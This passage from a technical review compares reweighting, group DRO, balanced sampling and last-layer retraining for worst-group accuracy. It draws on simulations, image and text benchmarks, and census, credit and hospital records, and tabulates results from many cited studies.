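Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested how the effect of these weights depends on a group's size and its prevalence, the share of its members who are positive. They simulated people in two groups, A and B, with three other inputs that had the same distribution in both. The log-odds of a positive label were a weighted sum of the inputs, plus 0.7, 0 or −0.7 for members of A. Prevalence was therefore 10% in B and 13.5%, 10% or 7% in A. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data, so there were six settings.

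Each of the 3,000 repetitions drew 10,000 people per setting, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The simulations used six types of model, each trained with and without the weights: two logistic regressions, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Every model received the group label as an input and predicted "positive" when its estimated probability was above 0.5.

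The weights made almost no difference when the groups had equal prevalence. When prevalence differed, the weights raised the share of true cases that the classifier missed in the higher-prevalence group. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Its share of the data | Rise in its share of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
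| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (13.5% against 10%) | 20% | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| A (13.5% against 10%) | 50% | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| B (10% against 7%) | 50% | 5.3 points | 53 | 42% |
| B (10% against 7%) | 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The last column gives the gap between the two groups' shares of missed cases, which the weights narrowed in all four settings. In the first row, the unweighted model missed 30.7% of A's cases and about 41% of B's. The weights raised A's figure to 36.8% and lowered B's to about 39%. The gap fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, and 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in A, the minority. In a population of 10,000 with this mix of groups, the weighted classifier misses about 16 more cases among the 2,000 people in A and 17 fewer among the 8,000 in B, so the total barely changes but the smaller group is worse off and the larger one gains slightly.

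A minority with the lower prevalence benefits instead. When group A made up 20% of the data and had a prevalence of 7%, reweighting lowered its rate of missed cases by 11.2 percentage points and raised the majority's by 2.0.

The other types of model showed the same pattern. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the rise ranged from 3.9 points with gradient boosting to 6.2 with the second logistic regression. In that setting, reweighting changed the decision tree's gap from 0.3 points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

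### Why the smaller group moves further

Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. In a large sample and a correctly specified logistic regression that includes the group label, the weights add the following amount to the log-odds of everyone in group g:

logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | g)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula moves each group towards the overall prevalence, which is always closer to the larger group's. In the first row of the table, the overall prevalence is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%, so A's log-odds shift by −0.26 and B's by 0.08. In the last row, the group with the higher prevalence makes up 80% of the data, and its log-odds shift by only −0.07.

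As with class weights, the shift is equivalent to changing the threshold. The reweighted model labels people positive if their true risk is above about 57% in group A and 48% in group B. The thresholds move in the same directions as under the fairness constraints that Yang and colleagues studied, but here the developer has not imposed a constraint and may not realise that the thresholds have moved.

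The weights only partly equalised the rates of positive prediction. When A had the higher prevalence, the difference between the groups fell from 4.1 points to 2.1. Two people with the same other inputs differ by 0.7 in log-odds if one belongs to A and the other to B, but the weights remove only 0.34, the difference in log-odds between the overall prevalences of 13.5% and 10%.

### Why overall accuracy hides the change

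Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every model in every setting, because the predictions that change are for people near the threshold, where either label is wrong about half the time. In the first row of the table, the weights remove about 154 positive predictions per 10,000 members of A. Of these, 82 were true cases and 72 were false alarms, so A's error rate rises by only about 0.1 points.

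Whether this is a serious harm depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In medicine a missed case is often much worse, but if so, a threshold of 0.5 was too high even before reweighting, since the unweighted model missed 31% of the cases in one group and 41% in the other. The simulations used only this threshold.

The weights are chosen to equalise the groups' rates of positive prediction, not to minimise the worst group's risk. The unweighted group-aware model is already close to the min-max solution, so moving its thresholds cannot lower either group's error rate by much. Missing fewer cases in B does not require any change in A. The simulation's equations imply that lowering B's threshold to about 40% would reduce its share of missed cases to A's 30.7%. Per 10,000 members of B, this would find about 100 more cases and add about 120 false alarms.

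Ionescu and colleagues suggest group-specific thresholds as an alternative but did not test them. Yang and colleagues note that laws on credit and employment often forbid setting thresholds by traits such as race or sex, while it may be allowed in medicine.

### When the shift corrects the records

All the labels in these simulations are accurate. In real records, a group's prevalence may appear low because doctors screen or treat its members less often. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression among women from racial and ethnic minorities. In such cases, the weights would raise the minority's predicted risk, which may partly correct the underestimate.

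For example, suppose that 10% of both groups are ill but the records miss three in ten of the minority's cases, so that its recorded prevalence is 7%. A minority patient with a true risk of 50% has a 35% chance of a recorded diagnosis, and a model trained without weights predicts 35%. If the minority makes up 20% of the data, Kamiran and Calders' weights raise this prediction to about 43%. The correction is incomplete because the weights use only the groups' overall prevalences. *Preparing for the bedside*, which adapted a postpartum-depression model for use in a health system, tried these weights on records of this kind. The researchers considered the recorded rate more likely to reflect treatment than true prevalence.

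The same weights can therefore help or harm a minority, depending on why its recorded prevalence differs from the majority's. The training data alone cannot show the reason, because a group with fewer cases can have the same records as a group whose cases are diagnosed less often.

### Leaving out the group label

Kamiran and Calders intended their weights for group-blind classifiers because they considered it contradictory to use a sensitive trait in decisions that should not depend on it. Ionescu and colleagues tested only models that were given the group label, though they point out that clinics often remove race from the inputs.

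In the simulated data, the weights would have almost no effect if the group label were removed. The other inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so a group-blind classifier predicts "positive" equally often in each. It would still miss more cases in the group with the higher prevalence, because more of that group's cases occur among people whose other inputs suggest a low risk. The table compares the options when A is a 20% minority with a prevalence of 13.5%. The last two rows are calculated from the simulation's equations, not simulated.

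| Classifier | Cases missed in A | Cases missed in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group-aware, unweighted | 31% | 41% |
| Group-aware, reweighted | 37% | 39% |
| Group-aware, threshold of 40% for B | 31% | 31% |
| Group-blind | 45% | 37% |

Removing the group label would harm the minority more than reweighting does. In real data, the other inputs usually carry some information about the group, which makes the effect harder to predict, as with the group-blind constraints of Yang and colleagues.

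Hou and Zhang simulated how much worse group-blind classifiers perform than group-aware ones when both must meet the same constraint. They capped the gap between two groups' true positive rates at values from 8 to 20 percentage points and aimed to stay within the cap in at least 95% of runs. Each run used equal numbers of examples to train a model and to adjust its decisions, and another 5,000 to test the result.

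The main setting had five normally distributed inputs and 1,000 examples for each of the first two steps. The second had only 500 for each, and positive cases from group 1 were harder to tell apart from the rest. The third had ten inputs with more extreme values, and the fitted model did not describe them correctly. The table shows the average error over 100 runs and, in brackets, the lowest error any classifier of that kind could achieve under the same limit.

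| Setting | Limit on the gap | Group-aware error | Group-blind error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 20 points | 17.0% (15.5%) | 25.3% (21.7%) |
| Main | 8 points | 18.3% (16.1%) | 31.2% (26.3%) |
| Fewer examples | 20 points | 26.2% (24.3%) | 29.5% (27.2%) |
| Fewer examples | 8 points | 26.6% (24.5%) | 31.8% (28.3%) |
| Extreme values | 20 points | 19.4% (14.6%) | 27.3% (21.4%) |
| Extreme values | 8 points | 20.9% (15.6%) | 33.3% (26.5%) |

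In the main setting, tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raises the group-aware classifier's error by 1.3 points and the group-blind classifier's by 5.9. At the tighter limit, the group-blind classifier's error is 12.9 points higher than the group-aware classifier's, and 10.2 of those points would remain even with unlimited data. The other 2.7 come from estimation, which is harder when the classifier also has to infer the group. These results agree with the theory, in which mistakes in guessing the group increase the group-blind classifier's error more as the limit tightens.

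The classifiers did not always stay within the limit. With a limit of 8 points, the group-blind classifier's gap exceeded 9.1 points in 5% of runs in the main setting and 13.7 points in 5% of runs with fewer examples. Hou and Zhang replaced the safety margin from their theorem with a smaller one because they thought the original might be too conservative in practice. An earlier method by Zeng and colleagues had a lower group-blind error in the main setting (27.2%), but its gap exceeded 20 points in 5% of runs.

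Hou and Zhang report the error for both groups together, so their tables do not show which group pays for the extra errors.

### How far simulated results carry over

In a simulation, researchers can change one feature of the data and hold the rest fixed. This let Ionescu and colleagues attribute the extra missed cases to group size and prevalence, which no study of a single hospital's records could do. Hou and Zhang could separate the effects of missing information and limited data only because they knew the true probabilities.

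The size of a simulated effect depends on numbers that the researchers chose. In the simulations of Ionescu and colleagues, the logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.96. The postpartum-depression models in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) averaged only 0.60 to 0.64 in records of 19,430 patients. If the inputs predict illness that weakly and one person in ten is ill, hardly anyone has a predicted risk above 50%. A threshold of 0.5 would then find almost no cases with or without the weights, and the figure of 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 would not apply.

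A clinic with such a model would use a lower threshold, perhaps 10%. With a shift of −0.26, members of the minority would then need a true risk of about 12.6% to be offered care. The clinic would need its own data to find out how many of its patients fall between 10% and 12.6%.

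## Benchmark experiments with neural networks

Researchers don't know the true probabilities behind real photographs and text, so they compare training methods by worst-group accuracy on test data. Since 2019, many of these comparisons have used the same four datasets.

### The four datasets

The fourth dataset, after Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, is CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled for toxicity. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 447,998 comments.

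| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Man or woman | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation (0.7%) |
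| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 16 or 4 | 447,998 in total | Depends on the grouping |

CivilComments has two common groupings. One crosses each of eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, black and white) with the toxicity label. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The other grouping records only whether a comment mentions any of these identities, which gives four groups when crossed with the label. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues point out that different papers use different versions, so their CivilComments scores may not be comparable (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025).

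Most studies take a network pretrained on general data, ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, and fine-tune it on the benchmark.

The label helps define the groups in all four datasets, so every classifier in these experiments is group-blind. A single classifier could still, in principle, be right on every group, so the benchmarks mostly test whether a training method can find one from a few dozen or a few thousand rare examples. They provide little evidence about the harder case where two groups need different answers for the same input, as they do when the input is "middle" in the three-value example.

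### Fixed weights and adaptive weights

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting and group DRO on three of the datasets. Their upweighting samples every group with equal probability, which amounts to inverse-frequency weighting. For each method they tried several L2 penalty strengths and kept the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average test accuracy in brackets.

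| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. Group DRO still led by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but each lead is at most about two standard errors, given the size of the test groups. Some of the lead on Waterbirds may also come from the extra term that group DRO adds to the losses of small groups. In a separate test with a strong L2 penalty, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Without this term, group DRO did worse on Waterbirds than upweighting did in the main comparison, although that comparison searched more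 settings.

On MultiNLI the 12.9-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, and upweighting did worse than ERM. Upweighting counted an example from the smallest group 44 times as much as one from the largest. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group, so the network fitted it very closely at the expense of the others. (They write that the group's training accuracy was extremely low, but their explanation makes sense only if its training loss was low.) Unlike group DRO's weights, fixed weights stay high even after a group's loss has fallen.

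This explanation fits the theory, in which the right weights depend on each group's difficulty as well as its size. Sagawa and colleagues did not test it directly, but Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained part of a network on MultiNLI data with different group ratios. Worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite a finding that the best mix for this dataset has more majority-group than minority-group examples.

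### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that developers rarely need anything more complicated than balanced sampling. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores for group balancing next to those for group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
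| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group balancing | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

Balancing is 2 points ahead of group DRO on CivilComments, about 4 behind on each image dataset and 8 behind on MultiNLI, so "nearly matches" is a fair description for three of the four datasets. The group DRO scores on the image datasets and MultiNLI come from Sagawa and colleagues, so the two methods were tuned differently. Tuning can matter a lot, as on MultiNLI, where equal sampling from the groups scored 64.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 69.6% here.

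Class balancing requires no attribute labels. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* that it scored 82.9% on CelebA, which is within 1.4 points of group balancing. Blond people are the rarer class, so giving them more weight also helps blond men. In MultiNLI the three classes are already the same size, so class balancing has nothing to correct, and its score of 68.0% is close to the 66.5% that To and colleagues report for ERM.

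How a developer balances the classes also matters. Discarding majority examples can badly harm ERM on Waterbirds, which is already small, while repeating minority examples or raising their weights can do so on CelebA and CivilComments. Since all three techniques give the classes equal influence, Hill and colleagues attribute the harm to the training process rather than the class proportions.

Tan and colleagues built a toolkit with nineteen training algorithms for text, including group DRO and Just Train Twice. It tests them on data where a document's source, such as the hospital that wrote a clinical note, predicts the label more or less strongly than it did in training. They found that balancing the training data to remove the link between source and label was still a strong baseline.

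### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which leaves almost all of the network unchanged. They argued that a network trained by ERM on Waterbirds does learn what a waterbird looks like, but that its last layer relies too heavily on the background. DFR has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which is a linear classifier.
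3. Refit the last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group.

DFR needs group labels only for the held-out examples, usually part of the validation set. Qiao and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, has clearly higher worst-group accuracy only on MultiNLI.

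LaBonte and colleagues later reported gains even when the held-out data were a random part of the training set, with the same imbalance. If so, retraining alone would weaken the shortcut. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, looked for a mechanism. Their first idea was neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Majority examples would largely determine where that point lies. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so gradient descent on them might find a maximum-margin boundary that did not depend on the background.

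The experiments did not support this idea. The representations had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The retrained last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor guide to its test accuracy.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage of training and for the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks trained on both the first-stage and the held-out data. Retraining clearly outperformed ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of the retrained networks had a correlation above 0.9 with that of ERM networks trained at the same ratio.

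This suggests that the balance of the held-out data accounts for most of the improvement. The earlier gains on Waterbirds came from retraining on part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Those on CelebA and CivilComments arose because the comparison was with ERM networks that repeated sampling of the rare class had already made worse. Last-layer retraining is still a way to use a few group labels with little computation, but Hill and colleagues expect that no version without group labels will do better than DFR.

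### Learning a weight for each example

Theory that takes the groups and weights as given leaves open which examples within a group should get more weight. Qiao and colleagues use an algorithm to choose a weight for each example. They first train a network with ERM on about 90% of the training data, then train its last layer on the remaining examples, which have weights but no group labels. They use half of the validation set, which has group labels, to adjust the weights and the other half to choose the final model.

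The adjustment uses an influence function, which estimates how much a group's loss would change if one example's weight rose slightly:

−(gradient of the group's loss) × (inverse curvature of the training loss) × (gradient of the example's loss)

Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradients are −3 for the group and −2 for the example, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −(−3)(−2)/4 = −1.5. Raising the example's weight by 0.01 would lower the group's loss by about 0.015, so the algorithm raises the weight. The groups with the highest losses affect the adjustment most, as in group DRO. With many parameters the curvature is a large matrix, but it is manageable when only the last layer changes.

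The method reached 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments, and averaged 82.5% over the four datasets, against 81.5% for DFR. Ignoring the curvature cut the average to 79.4%. The best weights raised the influence of the minority groups but did not make the groups equal, and the weights varied widely within each group. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the weighted examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the algorithm gave most of the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero.

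### Which group labels each method needs

Other methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice treats examples that a first model misclassifies as likely minority-group members. SSA, by Nam and colleagues, trains a model on the validation set to predict group labels, then uses its predictions for the training set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents POTER, which builds a reference set mostly from validation examples in minority groups. It gives a training example more weight the more closely it matches reference examples of the same class. Waterbirds on land get about 10 times the average weight, compared with 21 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

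Without identifying groups, To and colleagues replace the last layer with 15 small classifiers that label an image by its distance to a learned example, or prototype, of each class. Each classifier trains on a different random selection of validation data, and a penalty discourages them from using the same prototypes. The aim is for some of them to pick up cues that work for the minority.

The table lists worst-group accuracy by the group labels used to fit the model. The scores for class balancing, the prototype ensembles and the second ERM row come from To and colleagues, the POTER scores from Jo and colleagues, and the rest from Qiao and colleagues.

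| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| ERM, longer training | None | 77.9% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Class balancing | None | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Prototype ensemble | None | 94.1% | 84.6% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, only to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
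| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Influence-based weights | Validation | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Prototype ensemble with labels | Validation | 94.1% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | – | 71.0% |
| Group balancing | Training and validation | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

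Group labels for the validation set improve the prototype ensemble by about 6 points on CelebA and 4 on MultiNLI, but not on Waterbirds. One likely reason for the lack of gain on Waterbirds is that the ensemble trains on the validation data, which are already better balanced there than the training data. Labelling the training set as well brings no consistent gain, since several methods that use only validation labels match or beat group DRO, which also uses training labels.

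The categories are not clearly separated. To and colleagues list automatic feature reweighting, a last-layer method that gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong, among the methods without group labels, while Jo and colleagues list it among those that need validation labels. To and colleagues also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires groups of some kind.

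On Waterbirds, the ERM baseline ranges from 62.6% in Jo and colleagues' table to 77.9% in To and colleagues' table, where the networks trained for longer on more heavily altered copies of the images. This 15-point range is wider than the differences among most of the specialised methods. On CivilComments, the longer-trained ERM network does slightly better than the prototype ensemble fitted without group labels.

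### The best scores so far

The highest worst-group accuracies in these three comparisons are only a little above group DRO's.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Highest score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 91.4% | 94.1% | Prototype ensemble |
| CelebA | 88.9% | 91.0% | Progressive data expansion |
| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 78.5% | Influence-based weights |
| CivilComments | 70.0% | 72.9% | LEIA |

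Jo and colleagues report the scores for progressive data expansion, which uses group labels for all the training data, and for LEIA, a low-rank adaptation method by Gourabathina and colleagues that uses group labels only for validation. No method scores best on all four datasets.

The gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the test scores. The standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA imply that the worst test group has about 180 photographs, so the 2.1-point improvement on that dataset is a difference of about four photographs. Researchers have also compared methods on the same test sets for years, so some of the highest scores may be partly due to chance.

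### When the groups are the wrong ones

The benchmarks come with groups that already match the misleading shortcut. In practice, a developer may notice that a model does worse for women and define the groups by sex, although something else causes the gap. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model for which rebalancing the data by sex did not close the gap. The model was relying on chest drains and electrocardiogram wires, which were not equally common in men and women, and its accuracy was equal for both sexes once the test data were balanced for these.

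They recreated the situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments. In each, a misleading attribute agreed with the label in 87.5% of training cases and half of test cases. A second attribute, such as the patient's sex, did not cause the errors, but the misleading attribute agreed with the label in 95% of training cases for one value of the second attribute and 80% for the other. They then trained networks using up to 15 ways of forming the groups.

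Depending on the choice of groups, the ROC-AUC of group DRO and balanced sampling ranged from more than 0.07 above ERM to 0.08 below it. Groups that combined the misleading attribute with the label helped, while random groups and groups based on the second attribute usually did harm. Grouping by the second attribute alone made results worse in 10 of 16 experiments across four methods, even though ERM had a clear accuracy gap between those groups.

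This follows from the mixture formula. If a developer gives weight w to the 95% group and 1 − w to the 80% group, the misleading attribute agrees with the label in (80 + 15w)% of the weighted cases. This is at least 80% for any w, so the shortcut still helps the model predict the label. Defining groups by both the attribute and the label separates the cases where the shortcut works from those where it fails, and weighting these groups equally reduces the agreement to 50%.

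Accuracy on the worse-off side of the second attribute was also higher with groups based on the misleading attribute and the label than with groups based on the second attribute. Averaged over group DRO and balanced sampling, it was 77.9% with the former and 69.4% with the latter, compared with 70.5% under ERM. Groups that combined the label and both attributes gave the highest accuracy, 79.2%. Mistakes in the group labels did little harm until they affected more than 10% of cases, and splitting the right groups more finely made no significant difference.

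Alloula and colleagues studied only one cause of group differences, which they had built into the data themselves. They advise against reweighting when a developer does not know the cause. To and colleagues cite *Change is Hard*, which found that no existing method clearly beat ERM when a group was missing from the training data.

### Wrong labels and very small groups

Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses, which can distort group DRO's weights. Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds at random. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and on CelebA it fell from 89.3% to 54.8%. POTER, which does not use losses to set its weights, still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, though it relied on a validation set with correct labels.

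The group sizes explain the damage on Waterbirds. If the groups follow the recorded labels, flipping 30% of the labels moves about 1,050 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into the group "waterbird on land" and leaves only about 39 of that group's 56 genuine members. Group DRO would then protect a group that consists almost entirely of mislabelled landbirds.

The standard benchmarks also contain more examples from rare groups than many developers have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, limited most of their image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images from each rare group. They trained a network with ERM and then tried several methods of correcting it. On a CelebA task in which blond men were the only rare group, worst-group accuracy was 40.6% before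 correction, 41.8% after DFR and 43.0% after group DRO.

Group DRO sometimes helped even when data was scarce. On one set of tissue images from two hospitals, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%. The setup probably also hurt DFR, which normally uses held-out images but here had to reuse training images. The method that most often had the highest average group accuracy generates edited images to add to the rare groups. Bender helped develop it, and the experiments relied on a second model, trained on balanced data, to label the edited images correctly.

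Delzer and Bender also tested whether software could supply the missing group labels. They used a tool that clusters images by the regions that influenced the network's decision. It gave usable labels when the shortcut was as simple as a bright background, but not for sex in the hair-colour task. In another task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there.

Even with correct labels, two validation images per rare group are too few to choose a model. A model with 40% accuracy on a rare group has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly, and one with 70% accuracy has a 51% chance of misclassifying at least one. In some of Delzer and Bender's experiments, group DRO did better with the software's imperfect labels than with the true ones, which they attribute mainly to this unreliable model selection.

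## Evidence from census, credit and medical records

In census, credit and hospital records, groups are usually defined by traits such as sex, race or age, rather than by combinations of trait and label as in the image and text benchmarks. The trait is often a column in the table, so the developer must decide whether to give it to the model.

### ERM against min-max training on 36 tables

Singh and colleagues checked whether their theorem about ERM and recoverable groups describes real tabular data. Of their 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, 24 come from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. These cover three prediction tasks (income, employment and health insurance) in four states, each grouped once by sex and once by race. The other 12 include data on credit default, reoffending and intensive care. The smallest dataset has 299 rows.

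Every model received the group as an input. The researchers trained each of five model types with ERM and with MinimaxFair, Diana and colleagues' algorithm, which retrains the model with new group weights in every round. MinimaxFair could run for up to 10,000 rounds, or 200 for neural networks.

An ordinary significance test may find no difference between two methods only because there is too little data, so it cannot show that they do equally well. Singh and colleagues therefore started from the assumption that ERM's worst group does worse than the min-max model's by at least 0.01, which for accuracy is one percentage point. A p-value below 0.05 rejects that assumption. The table gives the p-values on held-out data.

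| Model type | Accuracy | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Decision tree, up to eight levels | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

On accuracy, ERM passed for all five model types. On log loss (average cross-entropy), it passed for three. It failed narrowly for the decision tree and also failed for logistic regression, where a p-value above 0.5 means that ERM's worst-group loss was on average more than 0.01 higher than the min-max model's. This fits the theory, since a linear model cannot follow a separate rule for each group. Very shallow trees have the same limitation, and on the training data ERM failed the accuracy test when the trees had two levels (p = 0.14).

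Some of the min-max models were poor. A second test, of whether the two methods were within a point of each other, implies that ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged more than a point higher than the min-max model's for linear support vector classifiers and neural networks. Singh and colleagues point out that MinimaxFair has no convergence guarantee for such models. ERM matching a badly optimised min-max model is weak evidence about the best achievable result, so their other comparison, with a separate model for each group, is useful. ERM was not inferior to the separate models on test accuracy for any of the five model types, though separate models have less data to learn from.

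They then removed the group column and repeated the experiment with four model types on up to 33 of the datasets. Group-blind ERM was still not inferior in test accuracy to the min-max models or the separate models. This may be partly because the remaining columns identified the groups with high precision on the training data.

The p-values overstate the certainty of these results. The test treats the 36 cases as independent, but two-thirds come from one survey, and each table from that survey appears twice with different groups. An average over many datasets can also hide a dataset on which ERM does badly.

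### Tree ensembles

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 types of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight tabular datasets. The groups were defined by combinations of two traits, usually race and sex. Four of the types were ensembles of decision trees trained with ERM, such as random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Seven were neural networks trained with robust objectives, including group DRO.

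No method had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than the best tree ensembles on any dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy. XGBoost also needed much less computation. On an income dataset with 499,350 rows, training 12,000 versions of XGBoost took one day on a CPU, while training 3,250 versions of a robust neural network took 58 days on a GPU.

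Gardner and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the training objective, because the robust objectives need a model that gradient descent can train, which rules out standard trees. Singh and colleagues partly fill this gap with MinimaxFair, which works with any model that accepts weighted examples. Random forests trained with the min-max objective had no clear advantage over other random forests. The tree ensembles' lead therefore probably comes from their overall accuracy on tabular data, which Gardner and colleagues also consider the likely cause.

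They also found that the metric used to pick the final model matters more for robust networks than for trees. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods, so picking the most accurate model usually gave good worst-group accuracy too. When they picked by conditional value at risk instead, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO networks fell significantly, but XGBoost's hardly changed.

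### Hospital records and medical scans

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a similar study on hospital records. Their five tasks were to predict death, a long stay or readmission among 212,140 hospital patients, and death in each of two intensive-care databases. They grouped patients by age, sex or race and ethnicity. They compared ERM on all the data with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO.

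With few exceptions, no approach beat ERM for any group. In the first task, ERM's ROC-AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and group DRO did not close this gap. The few improvements were mostly in calibration. For example, balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

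Raw losses are a poor guide here because death rates differ so much by age. Of patients aged 75 to 90, 4.1% died in hospital, against 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave everyone in a group the group's own death rate would have a cross-entropy of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Group DRO would therefore give the older group more weight even if the model already did as well as possible there. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss, which is much like minimising regret. Of the five, this version did the least harm with age groups, but it still did not beat ERM. They conclude that better predictions for a group may require more data on it, or less noisy data.

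*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) tested 11 training methods on ten sets of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. ERM models had clear gaps between groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type. No method, including group DRO and balanced sampling, was significantly better than ERM at raising the worst group's ROC-AUC. This is weaker evidence than Singh and colleagues' tests, because a real difference could have gone undetected. With about 20 combinations of dataset and trait, the paper's statistical test can separate two methods only if their average ranks differ by more than three places out of 11.

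Changing how the final model was selected did help. Zong and colleagues trained many versions with ERM and picked the Pareto-efficient version with the best worst-group result. Its worst-group ROC-AUC was significantly better than that of the version with the best overall ROC-AUC, and its overall ROC-AUC was not significantly worse. This step takes little extra work, but selecting by the worst group did not improve the worst-group result in Pfohl and colleagues' main task.

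Two newer studies report gains from min-max training in medical settings that differ from these. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by the combination of tests they had. Patients with fewer tests are harder to diagnose however good the model is, so the method minimises the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and an estimate of the lowest loss it could reach. They report up to 79% lower worst-group loss than competing methods. The gains appeared when groups differed in their lowest possible losses, or when groups were too small to train a good model alone but data from other groups helped.

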